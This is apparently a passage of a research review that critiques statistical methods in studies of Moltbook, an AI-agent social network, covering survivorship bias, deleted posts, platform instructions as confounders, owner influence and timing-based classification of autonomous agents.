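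Wiz counted 17,000 owners, who had an average of 88 accounts each. Agents with the same owner may share a model, settings and a purpose, so 88 of them provide much less information than 88 independent observations. Gautam and colleagues' archive has a field for the X handle of each agent's owner, which researchers could use to group agents, but a person with several X accounts would still count as several owners.

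### Which language models run the accounts

Moltbook does not show which model wrote a post. Lin and colleagues searched for model names in the introductions that 10,465 agents posted in 17 welcome submolts. About 1,300 agents named a model family: 1,014 Claude, 82 Gemini, 63 MiniMax, 62 Llama, 35 GPT, and a few others. Another 2,359 mentioned OpenClaw but no model, and most of the rest gave no indication of their model.

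Claude accounts for 79% of the agents that named a model, but its share of all agents could be quite different. If agents running on Claude are three times as likely to name their model as other agents, Claude's true share among the 10,465 is about 55%. The agents that introduced themselves were only 6.1% of the agents in the study. Even a named model may be wrong, because the search counted any mention of a model's name, and owners can switch models or use a cheaper one for heartbeats. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the configuration files stay on the owner's private system, where a crawler cannot read them.

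If researchers don't know which model each agent runs on, a study of Moltbook describes a mixture of models in unknown proportions. Suppose agents on one model warn others about 30% of dangerous instructions, and agents on another model about 5%. If 40% of agents use the first model, a researcher will find a rate of 15%, which isn't the rate for either model. If more owners then switch to the first model, the rate will rise, and it may look as though the agents have learned from one another.

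Lin and colleagues tried to compare model families in one analysis. But only 82 Claude agents, nine Gemini agents and seven Llama agents had written enough to include, and there were too few GPT agents to analyse.

### How quickly agents fall silent

By October, De Marzo and colleagues had recorded posts or comments from 184,909 agents, or about 12% of the 1.5 million accounts registered early on. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, give a later figure of 2.8 million accounts, which would put the share below 7%. Scripts probably registered many of the other accounts in bulk. Some may have read posts and voted, but the API does not reveal who voted.

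Activity peaked during the launch, when about 124,000 agents were active in one week. They made up two-thirds of all the agents that ever posted or commented. The weekly number later fell by more than a factor of ten, and by October only a few tens of new agents were arriving each day.

Individual lifespans are harder to measure. *Let There Be Claws* reports a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded post or comment. The median is low mainly because 46.3% of accounts have only one recorded post or comment, and so a lifespan of zero. About three-quarters of the accounts with two or more lasted at least an hour (40.8% of all accounts).

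The dataset's missing posts also make agents' lifespans look shorter. If agents post once a day for ten days and a crawl captures 5% of posts at random, 79% of the agents that appear in the data will seem to have posted once and left.

A short crawl similarly limits the lifespans that can be observed. In *Let There Be Claws*, the average observed lifespan falls from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because an agent that first posts twelve hours before the crawl ends cannot be observed for more than twelve hours.

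Zerhoudi and colleagues had a more complete dataset covering 40 days of activity. Among the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, they counted an agent as stopped if it had done nothing in the last two days of the crawl. By this definition, 92.7% had stopped. They contrast this with Reddit, where 50–60% of new users stay beyond their first week. But an agent that posted daily for five weeks and then stopped would count as a dropout by their definition and as retained by the Reddit measure.

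Two days without a post is also too short a gap to show that an agent has stopped. An agent that posts at random times, once a week on average, has a 75% chance of posting nothing in any two-day period. The 92.7% figure therefore includes some agents that were still running. Li had a similar problem with 629 agents whose regular posting times suggested that they were running unprompted. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, 474 of them posted nothing in the added four days. Li suggests that many were abandoned experiments, but a few days of silence is not enough to show that.

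Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the largest group of dropouts in their data, last active around 1–2 February, as agents from a growth surge that did not last. But Moltbook went offline and reset its login tokens at that time, so any agent whose owner did not reconnect it would also have stopped then.

### How dropout imitates change

Suppose a site has 900 short-lived agents that show some trait in 10% of their posts, and 100 lasting agents that show it in 40%. If all agents post equally often, the trait appears in 13% of posts. When the short-lived agents leave, the figure rises to 40%, even though no agent has changed its behavior.

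The share of posts with the trait rises slowly at first. It is 15.5% when half of the short-lived agents have gone and 25% when only 100 remain. On a chart, this would look like a habit spreading faster and faster through the community.

Chen and colleagues report a rise in positive tone on Moltbook that could have occurred because some agents left. They scored 1.55 million comments with VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text from −1 to +1 by the words in it. The average score rose from 0.276 in Moltbook's first eleven days to 0.353 in the week from 10 February. Over the same period, the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 to 1.7. They conclude that casual and negative participants left first.

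They did not follow individual commenters, however, and some of their other results fit this explanation poorly. If negative agents had left first, the share of negative comments should have dropped noticeably, but it fell only from 21.4% to 20.0%. The share of neutral comments fell much more, from 18.2% to 12.1%. The average comment also grew from 289 to 518 characters, and longer texts usually contain more emotional words, so VADER is less likely to rate them as neutral.

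The departure of a few prolific accounts could also have raised the average. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments up to 5 February and then almost stopped. If they wrote the same share of Chen and colleagues' early comments, with an average score of 0.11, and everyone else averaged 0.353 throughout, the overall average would have risen from about 0.276 to 0.353 when they left, as Chen and colleagues found. Separate averages for these four accounts would show whether this happened.

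Chen and colleagues also suggest that posts became more substantial, citing a rise in median length from 486 to 678 characters between the first period and 7–9 February. But they measured only the posts that were still on the site a week later. More than two-thirds of the posts they had found from those three days were gone by then, and most of the missing posts were spam.

New arrivals can change an average as much as departures. *Agents in the Wild* reports that average sentiment fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as large numbers of agents joined at the end of January. It compares this with "Eternal September", the period when a constant stream of newcomers overwhelmed the customs of early internet forums. A researcher would have to score the established agents' posts separately to find out whether those agents also became more negative.

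Turnover can also hide a change. Li found that the share of agents with regular posting times was almost the same after fourteen days as after ten. Longer observation lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points, because some agents that first looked regular turned out not to be, but newcomers, many of them regular, raised it by 4.6 points.

*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem in Reddit comments and submissions from 2007 to 2014. When users were grouped by the year they joined, comments in every group became longer after an initial drop. The average comment across the site still became shorter, because later groups wrote shorter comments and made up a growing part of the site. That decline could be mistaken for users making less effort over time. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups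 are combined.

Reddit users who had been on the site longer posted more on average because less active users had left. Individual users were about as active when they joined as they would ever be.

### Deleted posts

An agent can also disappear from the data when its posts go missing. Chen and colleagues crawled Moltbook on 9 February and again on 16 February, and 57,093 posts from the first crawl were missing from the second. They attribute this to Moltbook's removal of spam, and 86.8% of the missing posts matched their spam keywords. The other 7,500 or so may include spam that the keywords missed, as well as ordinary posts that someone deleted or the second crawl failed to find.

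Spam makes up 18.6% of the combined dataset, which includes the missing posts, compared with 2.1% of the posts that survived. The losses were also uneven over time. Of the posts that Chen and colleagues had found from 9 February, 89% were gone a week later, compared with about 1% of those from the first eleven days. A researcher who started crawling in mid-February would have seen much less spam than agents saw on the site on 9 February.

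Deletion may also explain some of the disagreement between datasets. De Marzo and colleagues, who collected posts as they appeared, had 369,209 up to 8 February, while Chen and colleagues' second crawl found only about 213,000 up to 9 February. The difference of at least 156,000 posts is far more than the 57,093 that Chen and colleagues identified as deleted, but they could detect deletions only among the 93,171 posts in their first crawl.

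Political tweets also disappear unevenly. Bastos (2021), in *This Account Doesn't Exist*, studied tweets from the last days of the Brexit referendum campaign and found that a third were no longer available. The missing pro-Leave tweets outnumbered all the pro-Remain tweets in the collection. Anyone who collected the tweets late would therefore have underestimated the Leave side's share of the debate.

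Some datasets keep suspicious posts but mark them. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 10.0% of posts carry a spam flag. Gautam and colleagues count a post as spam if the same agent has used the same title more than once, which applies to 14.3% of their posts. Neither rule catches all the token-minting commands, and because the rules differ, two researchers who both say they removed spam may have analysed very different kinds of post.

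### Minimum-activity rules

Many studies include only agents that have posted several times. This is often reasonable, since a researcher cannot measure how regularly an agent posts from a single post. But it excludes many of the agents that left early.

| Study | Activity required | Agents left out |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Five posts | 46,094 of 55,932 (82%) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, dropout analysis | Five posts or comments | 67,043 of 120,852 (55%) |
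| Gautam and colleagues, risk scores | Two posts | 50,194 of 175,886 (29%) |

An agent that visits every four hours and writes one post each time needs 16 hours to reach five posts, while a script can do it in seconds. Li's five-post rule therefore favours agents that either stayed for a while or posted very fast, and the results may not apply to the 82% of agents that did neither.

Researchers can work out how much the missing agents could matter by assuming first that none of them have the trait being measured, and then that all of them do. Gautam and colleagues give each agent a risk score based on signs such as duplicate posts and attempts to hijack other agents with hidden instructions. Among the agents with at least two posts, 38,029, or 30%, were in the high-risk group. The share among all agents would be 22% if none of the excluded agents were high-risk and 50% if all of them were.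 For Li's much stricter rule, the same calculation gives a range so wide that it is almost useless. Regular posters were 15% of the agents Li could classify, but could be anywhere from 3% to 85% of all agents.

### How to separate turnover from change

The simplest remedy is to divide agents into cohorts by when they first posted and follow each cohort separately. Barbosa and colleagues used yearly cohorts, but on Moltbook the cohorts would have to cover days, because so many agents arrived within a week or two. If a trait becomes more common across the site but not within any cohort, new arrivals are the likely cause.

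Agents also leave each cohort at different times, so Barbosa and colleagues divided their cohorts again by how long users stayed. This directly tests the composition explanation. If the agents that left had written more negative comments in their first days than those that stayed, their departure would make the site more positive. If the two groups were alike at first, the change must have come later.

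A researcher could also compare each agent with itself, for example by taking the agents in Chen and colleagues' data that commented in both the first and last periods and subtracting each one's average sentiment in the first period from its average in the last. If the differences centred on zero, the rise in sentiment would come from turnover. Feng and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month, so enough data exists for such comparisons.

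Lin and colleagues inferred each word's meaning from the words that appear near it, and found that meanings shifted from week to week about twice as much on Moltbook as on Reddit. Turnover among authors could produce such shifts, but the language of individual agents was also unstable. Among 4,020 agents with enough text in at least four weeks, it varied almost six times as much as that of users of PTT, a Taiwanese forum. Turnover is probably not the whole explanation. The comparison with PTT is rough because the Moltbook samples covered weeks and the PTT samples covered months, and shorter samples are noisier.

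Comparing each agent with itself over time has two limits. It covers only agents that stayed, and an account can keep its name while its owner changes the model behind it.

Survival curves deal with the problem that some agents are still active when a crawl ends. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share of agents that survive each period among those a researcher could still observe, and then multiplies these shares:

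S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of agents still active and under observation at the start of a period, and d is the number that stop during it. Suppose that 40 of 100 agents stop in their first week. Another 30 last the week but joined too late for the crawl to cover their second. Of the other 30, 10 stop in their second week. The estimated share that lasts two weeks is 0.6 × 20/30, or 40%. Counting the late joiners as dropouts would give only 20%. The method assumes that late joiners would have lasted about as long as earlier ones, which is doubtful on Moltbook, so each cohort should have its own curve. The researcher also has to choose a period of silence long enough to show that an agent has stopped.

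De Marzo and colleagues avoided the cutoff problem in a similar analysis of posts by tracking posts from the 15th of each month, from February to August, for exactly 30 days each. How long posts kept receiving comments followed nearly the same distribution every month, even though the number of active agents had fallen more than tenfold.

Finally, researchers can weight the remaining agents by the inverse of their chance of remaining. In the example with 1,000 agents, suppose that 90 of the 900 short-lived agents are still active, along with all 100 lasting ones. The trait then appears in 26% of posts. Counting each of the 90 ten times, for itself and nine that left, returns the average to 13%. This works only if the researcher can use early posts to tell the two groups apart, and if the agents that remain in each group are like those that left. Some agents of each kind must also remain.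 If all 900 short-lived agents had left, the trait would appear in 40% of posts, and weighting could not correct the estimate.

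## How do the platform's own instructions shape what agents write?

At each scheduled visit, an agent reads Moltbook's instructions shortly before it writes anything. Moltbook also decides which communities a new agent joins, how often it may post and which posts other agents can see. Most of these rules change how agents behave, so their influence would remain even in a perfect archive.

The platform's instructions introduce confounding, not selection bias. Researchers who compare Moltbook with Reddit usually want to know how AI agents differ from people. But Moltbook's agents differ from Reddit's users both in being language models and in working through a checklist, and researchers cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the two makes the agents behave differently.

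Unlike selection bias, the error from instructions does not depend on π, the chance that a post reaches the researcher. It is

E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

where Y₁ is what an agent does under Moltbook's instructions and Y₀ is what it would do on the same site under different ones. Suppose that agents would follow 20% of the authors they upvote if Moltbook gave no advice, but follow 2% because Moltbook advises against it. A complete record of follows would give 2%, which is right for the site but says little about how readily agents form ties.

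### What Moltbook tells agents

Two stored copies of skill.md show how much the instructions changed. The first, Moltbook's *SKILL.md*, predates its first listing in the skills.sh directory on 13 February 2026. The second, Moltbook's *skill_book.md*, is a later version of the same file.

| | Early copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Every four hours or more | Every 30 minutes |
| Following other agents | "should be RARE" | "don't be shy" |
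| Posts | 10 an hour | One every 30 minutes |
| Comments | 50 an hour | 50 a day, 20 seconds apart |
| Cryptocurrency | No rule | Automatic removal unless the submolt allows it |
| Before a post becomes visible | Nothing | A maths puzzle, except for trusted agents |

The daily limit on comments per agent fell from 1,200 to 50, so differences in activity per agent across these versions partly reflect the limits. Similarly, a researcher who found few follows in early February might conclude that agents are uninterested in one another, when Moltbook had told them to follow hardly anyone.

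Agents also receive instructions in the server's replies. In the later version, an agent starts each visit by requesting a dashboard, which includes a list of things to do next. One example on the list is to "read and respond to build karma". An agent that does so may look as if it cares about status, but both the action and the goal of building karma came from Moltbook's dashboard.

In a log from ChatBotKit, one agent fetched the latest instructions, commented, marked its notifications as read and reported that it had completed all its tasks. A crawl would have recorded only the comments.

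### Rules that also hide posts

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the puzzles as a kind of CAPTCHA, but one designed to let language models in and keep simpler scripts out. The example in the later skill.md is a garbled sentence about a lobster that swims at twenty metres and slows by five. The agent has five minutes to send back the answer, "15.00", and its post stays hidden until it does.

This rule affects which posts are visible. If weaker models fail the puzzles more often, the visible posts will over-represent stronger models. A crawl may still include the hidden posts, as the dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues does. In the week after 25 February, 66.8% of new posts in that dataset were pending, meaning that nobody had yet solved their puzzles. Other agents could hardly comment on posts they could not see, so the puzzles may explain some of the lack of comments that researchers report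 on Moltbook.

The platform automatically removes posts that break its cryptocurrency rule, but a fast enough crawler can collect them first. The rule may also discourage agents from writing such posts at all.

### The five default submolts

Every new agent is automatically subscribed to the submolts "announcements", "general", "introductions", "blesstheirhearts" and "todayilearned", so these subscriptions don't show what interests an agent. De Marzo and colleagues leave these five out when they analyse how posts and subscribers are spread across communities, because their special visibility makes them a poor guide to how communities grow by themselves.

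Among the remaining submolts, large communities are rarer than on Reddit. The exponents De Marzo and colleagues report imply that submolts above a given size are about 25 times as common as those above ten times that size. On Reddit, the ratio is about seven. Reddit also subscribed new users to default communities for years, so the comparison is fair only if the Reddit figure also excludes those communities.

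The exclusion suits a study of how communities grow but not a study of what agents write, because "general" alone has 63.4% of the posts in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues. They attribute this share partly to the archived instruction files, where every example posting command uses "general", so an agent that copies the command and changes only the text will post there without choosing to. They also attribute it to token-minting scripts, which produced 64.1% of the posts in "general".

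They calculate that "general" would fall to about 23% of all posts without the minting commands, but this removes the commands from "general" while leaving them in the site's total. If the commands are removed from both, "general" still has about 38% of the remaining posts, on a site with 5,400 communities. The posting examples may well explain much of that share, although a submolt with such a broad name would probably attract many posts anyway.

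### "My human" and other suggestions

Agents on Moltbook often call their owners "my human". Li found the phrase in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown around 1 February. Moltbook itself calls the owner "your human" from the registration step onwards, and an agent writing in the first person only has to change "your" to "my". The phrase may therefore not reflect affection, or a joke about ownership that agents developed among themselves.

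Li writes that the exact phrase "my human" appears in skill.md, but the suggestion the paper quotes is to "share something you helped your human with today", and the early copy also has only "your human". Agents' use of "my human" probably still comes from skill.md.

After the shutdown, the phrase appeared in only 7.0% of posts. Li attributes this to a temporary disruption of Moltbook's suggestions. But greetings, personal updates and other casual posts also fell by 59.8%, and promotional posts increased, so agents had fewer occasions to mention an owner. To test whether the phrase comes from Moltbook, researchers could check how often OpenClaw agents that haven't read Moltbook's files use it elsewhere.

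Even if the phrase is borrowed, the rest of the post may not be. For example, an agent that complains about its human's working hours could be describing something in its own records.

Li also searched 91,792 early posts for three topics that Moltbook had suggested. Only 2,833 posts, or 3.09%, matched.

| Suggested topic | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Life as an AI or agent | 2.20% |
| Something the agent helped its human with | 0.57% |
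| Advice on a tricky problem | 0.32% |

Posts that followed Moltbook's suggestions received 72.88 upvotes on average, compared with 17.53 for other posts, but almost the same number of comments (23.5 and 23.3). The typical difference in upvotes is much smaller, since Li's rank test implies that a random suggested post outranked a random other post about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A few very popular posts must account for most of the gap in average upvotes. The votes do not show that the suggestions made posts better, because the agents that followed them may have differed in other ways, such as how early they joined.

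The 3.09% figure probably underestimates Moltbook's influence, because the search covered only three specific suggestions. The early skill.md also encourages agents to welcome newcomers and start discussions about AI. In Jiang and colleagues' count, the most common kinds of post included greetings and posts about agents' identity and consciousness.

But language models might write such posts without any suggestion from the platform. Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, attributed the posts to the models, writing that a conversation between many Claudes eventually turns to consciousness. Moltbook's suggestions and the models' own tendencies would produce similar posts, so researchers cannot tell the two causes apart by counting posts.

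### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure the effect of instructions. They used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to collect 41 snapshots of Moltbook's files from 30 January to 5 March (27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md). They found six changes between successive snapshots, and compared activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, or four days after it for the last change.

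| Date | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Median wait for a first comment: 36 to 51 seconds. Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | At most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
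| 14 February | No crypto promotion in "general" | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Maths puzzles, and looser advice on following | Posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day. Spam-flagged: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that puts replies on an agent's own posts first, adds upvoting and discourages routine posting | Posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day. Comments with an upvote: 4.4% to 4.8% |

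Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps change behaviour immediately, but that agents ignore soft advice. Their main example is upvoting, which Moltbook had long encouraged in skill.md. Agents rarely upvoted comments while the checklist had no step for it.

They also attribute behaviour that shifted after the instructions changed, such as the number of posts, to the instructions, but attribute behaviour that stayed the same throughout, such as the agents' flattering tone and similar profiles, to the language models.

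### Did the changes cause the shifts?

The study has no comparison group of agents unaffected by a given change, and a lot else happened on Moltbook in those weeks. The week before 8 February includes most of the outage, the relaunch and the 5 February change, and the week after includes the token-minting surge. Minting commands attract few comments, so the surge could also explain much of the fall after 5 February in the share of posts with a comment.

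Accounts could exceed some of the limits in the platform's instruction files. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 118,199 comments on 5 February, five days after the files set a limit of 100 comments a day per account, which would have allowed them 400 in total.

The restrictions of 8 February are the best example of a hard limit, but the results do not fit them well. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, which should be impossible with a maximum of three. Subtracting posts from total actions leaves about 29 comments per new agent before the change and 0.4 after it, although Moltbook allowed 20. The limit alone could have caused this drop only if at most 2% of new agents had been writing 20 or more comments, and those agents had averaged well over a thousand each.

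A change in who was joining more likely explains much of the drop. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 to 68,629 between the two weeks, and many of them may have been minting scripts, for which commenting serves little purpose.

The crypto rule of 14 February probably did not cause most of the fall in crypto posts in "general". The study's figures imply that crypto posts there fell by 83%, but that all other posts, which the rule did not cover, fell by 79%. Posting had peaked on 11 and 12 February, so it might have dropped the following week without any new rule. Sites often introduce rules when a problem is at its worst, which makes the rules look more effective than they are.

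This comparison is rough because the count of crypto posts seems to miss some minting commands. Minting commands make up 64.1% of posts in "general" over the whole period, but the crypto share is at most 55.2% in any of the weeks compared. If many of the posts counted as "other" were also minting commands, the rule may have had a larger effect than the comparison suggests.

Two changes appeared together on 25 February, so their effects cannot be separated. The puzzles also seem to have started before Moltbook described them in skill.md that day, because 10.9% of posts in the previous week had already failed verification. The rise in spam-flagged posts could come from stricter flagging as well as from more spam.

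Posting fell after 1 March, following an unexplained surge in late February, but was still higher than before the surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues split their data at 5 March, when the Wayback Machine first captured the new checklist. If Moltbook had introduced the checklist on 1 March, the "before" data would include four days under it.

The March results also give little support to the idea that checklist steps take effect immediately. The new checklist made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The share of comments with an upvote rose by 0.4 percentage points, but the share of posts with one fell by 1.6 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents needed more time to return to their own threads, but an agent that visits every 30 minutes would have read the new checklist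 about 190 times in four days.

It is also unclear which instructions count as hard. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall in posting to the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which they treat as a structural constraint, but it is a request, much like the advice on upvoting that agents supposedly ignored. Unless researchers classify instructions before looking at the results, they risk calling an instruction hard because behaviour changed after it.

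The conclusion about the models is weak for a different reason. None of the six changes addressed tone or profiles, so there was no reason to expect either to shift. Moltbook's constant advice to be friendly could explain a friendly tone just as well as the models' training could. Agents' absence from their own threads is attributed both to the platform's instructions, because the checklist lacked a step for taking part in them, and to the models, because the absence persisted after the changes.

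Other evidence suggests that many accounts do not simply carry out the checklist. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites Eziz's finding that the four-hour heartbeat did not reliably appear in posting times. Agents that visit on schedule may post only on some visits, and owners can change the interval. The instructions still very probably influence agents that follow them, but the six comparisons do not show how much, or which kinds of instruction matter most.

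### Finding a comparison group

Changes on human platforms distort data in the same way, and some researchers have found better comparisons. *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026) studied arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, after it tightened its rules on who needs an endorsement to submit. The rules took effect in mathematics in early December 2025 and in other fields on 21 January 2026. New entries in mathematics fell by 6.1% after the December change. In January, new entries dropped sharply in computer science and physics, but not in mathematics.

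This pattern makes a general January slump an unlikely explanation. It also shows how a site's rule can mislead people who use its data for another purpose. Anyone measuring interest in physics by new arXiv entries would have seen what looked like a sudden drop.

If a rule changes everywhere at once, researchers can compare groups that it affected to different degrees. *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?* (2026) studies a scooter company that removed its mode without a speed limit from all 52 of its cities in December 2023. The study compares cities where riders had used the mode a lot with cities where they had used it little. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference in how they changed shows the effect of removing the mode.

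Moltbook's changes offer similar opportunities:

- **New-agent limits:** these applied only for 24 hours, so agents a few days older could serve as a comparison group.
- **The crypto rule:** this named only "general" at first, so researchers could look at crypto posts in other submolts. They would have to check whether the scripts had simply moved there.
- **Visit frequency:** agents that joined before 5 February may have kept the four-hour entry in their own checklists. A crawl does not record which version an agent uses, but its joining date is a rough guide.

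Moltbook itself could run a controlled experiment, because agents fetch heartbeat.md from its server at each visit. It could randomly give half the agents a version with "your owner" in place of "your human", and compare how often each half writes "my human". The other instruction files would need the same edit. Agents read one another's posts, so the phrase could spread from one half to the other and make the effect look smaller than it is.

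## How much of the content comes from the agents' human owners?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the owners' share of Moltbook's content. The best-known attempt, by Li, uses the timing of posts to tell prompted agents from unprompted ones. The longer version of the paper labels 55% of classifiable agents as human-influenced, but that group would also include many agents that run entirely on schedule.

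### What owners do

Owners can be involved in a post to very different degrees.

| What the owner does | Who chooses the subject | Who writes the text | When posts appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts through the API | Owner | Owner or a script | Any time |
| Orders a particular post | Owner | Model | When the owner is active |
| Writes a persona or checklist | Owner and model | Model | On schedule |
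| Only installs the agent | Model, influenced by the feed and Moltbook's files | Model | On schedule |

According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a person could at first publish under an agent's name with an ordinary web request, and the site had no way to check whether an AI had written the text. Moltbook later added maths puzzles, but these are only a small obstacle because a person can have a model solve them.

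Some cases fit no single row of the table. The agent S1nth, quoted in *Autoreflection*, wrote that its owner had simply told it to "go post". If so, the owner decided when S1nth posted but not the topic.

Owners can also influence an agent less visibly, through its persona files. *When Agents Talk* compares Moltbook's agents to programmable personas because these files can set their beliefs, tone and the topics they engage with. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, waking them every 20 minutes with a short prompt and a seven-step checklist. The researchers used the checklist instead of ordering each post, but they had still written most of what the agents read before posting.

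An agent whose owner changes nothing still gets text written by OpenClaw's developers. In July 2026, the template for SOUL.md, the personality file, began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that reads this in every session may write about its identity without encouragement from its owner.

Owners can also influence agents that belong to other people. AI-Noon is the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, and its files include Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. On 29 January it suggested the isnād, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate a saying of the Prophet, as a model for checking information. The prominent agent eudaemon_0 adopted the idea, and by 8 February the word appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other agents, only 34 of which named AI-Noon. The word's use seems to have started with one household's configuration, but a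 researcher might mistake it for a general habit of language models.

Researchers make very different assumptions about human involvement. Li and colleagues, who tested whether agents adapt to votes, write that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how accounts on Moltbook make claims about identity, warns that it did not check whether the accounts were non-human.

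### How many owners there are

Wiz's figures of about 17,000 owners and 1.5 million registered accounts give an average of 88 accounts per owner. A researcher learns less from 88 accounts with the same owner than from 88 independent accounts.

The size of this loss follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose each owner has m accounts. Let σ² be the variance of some trait among accounts, and r the correlation between two accounts of the same owner. The variance of one owner's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

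mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the accounts were independent, the variance would be mσ², so the factor in brackets is the design effect. The same correction applies to posts written after reading the same feed. With 88 accounts per owner and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 87 × 0.2, or 18.4. All 1.5 million accounts would then be as informative as about 82,000 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 4.3 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

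The design effect depends on the number of accounts per owner in the sample, not on the whole site. In a random sample of 10,000 of these accounts, each would share its owner with only 0.6 others on average, and the design effect would be about 1.1. Very unequal ownership makes the design effect much larger. If 99 owners have one account each and another has 8,701, the average is still 88, but the 8,800 accounts together provide only about as much information as five independent ones. In that case, it would be much better to average each owner's accounts first and then average across owners.

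Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner probably doesn't apply to the agents that post. Li found 18,651 X accounts behind 22,020 posting agents, or 1.2 agents per account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and only eight of them had more than one agent. Wiz's figure is probably higher because it includes every registration, and most registered accounts have no confirmed owner. In June 2026, Moltbook listed 206,839 verified agents among 2.9 million registered ones.

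Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there are no bot farms on Moltbook, but one person can open many X accounts. If Moltbook allows each X account to confirm only one agent, their data would show one agent per owner even if one person used many accounts to run many agents. Of the X accounts in the data, 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and at least half had no followers.

*Agents in the Wild* used agents' behaviour to look for groups with the same owner. It found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, activity at the same times or duplicate text, in 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%). In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same token-minting command 2,411 times. But minting commands have a fixed format, so unrelated owners who wanted the same token would also post identical text.

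Li's search for similar names assigned 31% of agents to groups such as "xmolt" (166 agents) and "Gpt" (125), but different owners could easily have chosen "Gpt" independently. Without better ownership data, researchers can't tell whether the design effect for active agents is close to 1 or many times larger.

### Li's timing method

Li reasoned that an unprompted agent posts at regular intervals, because its heartbeat wakes it on a schedule, whereas an owner may order a post at any time. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts:

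coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation of 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.5. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced, and divided these groups further at 0.3 and 2.0.

The first version of *The Moltbook Illusion* covers ten days and classifies agents with at least three posts. The longer version covers fourteen days and classifies agents with at least five.

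| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | First version (7,807 agents) | Longer version (9,838 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The requirement of three or five posts leaves 35% of agents in the first version and 18% in the longer one.

Even for these agents, the coefficient can be unreliable. An agent with three posts has only two gaps, which can be similar by luck. If it posts at random times, its chance of a coefficient below 0.5 is 35% or 50%, depending on which of two common formulas Li used for the standard deviation. With five posts, the chance is still 13% or 20%. Li counts 15.3% of agents as autonomous, which is about the share that random timing would produce if every agent had five posts. Agents with many posts would rarely look regular by luck, so the number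 counted as autonomous by accident depends on how many agents were near the minimum number of posts.

### Unprompted agents that look irregular

The opposite error may be more common. All the agents in this table follow their schedules without any orders from their owners.

| Unprompted agent | Coefficient | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Visits every four hours and always posts | 0 | Autonomous |
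| Visits every four hours and posts half the time | 0.7 | Unclear |
| Has ten four-hour gaps, then forty half-hour gaps | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Has ten four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half-hour, but stops for 8.5 hours each night | 1.9 | Human-influenced |

The second agent has nothing to post on some visits. If an agent posts at each visit with probability p, its coefficient is √(1 − p) in the long run, so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits.

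The third agent follows Moltbook's instructions, which changed on 5 February from visiting every four hours to visiting every half hour. That date falls in the middle of the fourteen days covered by the longer version of Li's paper, but Li assumes visits every four hours throughout. An agent that followed the instructions perfectly could look irregular for that reason alone.

The fourth agent was active before and after the closure at the start of February. Its eleven gaps average 7.6 hours with a standard deviation of 11.5 hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.5. Li does not describe removing the closure from the gaps. If Li did leave it in, even an agent that posted every four hours from launch until the end of the fourteen days, except during the closure, would have a coefficient just above 1 and count as human-influenced.

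The fifth agent runs on a laptop that its owner switches off at night. *Autoreflection* lists other causes of irregular timing, such as replies to mentions, retries after errors, and owners who run out of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the researchers had to restart some sessions by hand and sometimes changed how often their agents ran. That would have made the agents' timing less regular even if no one had told them to post.

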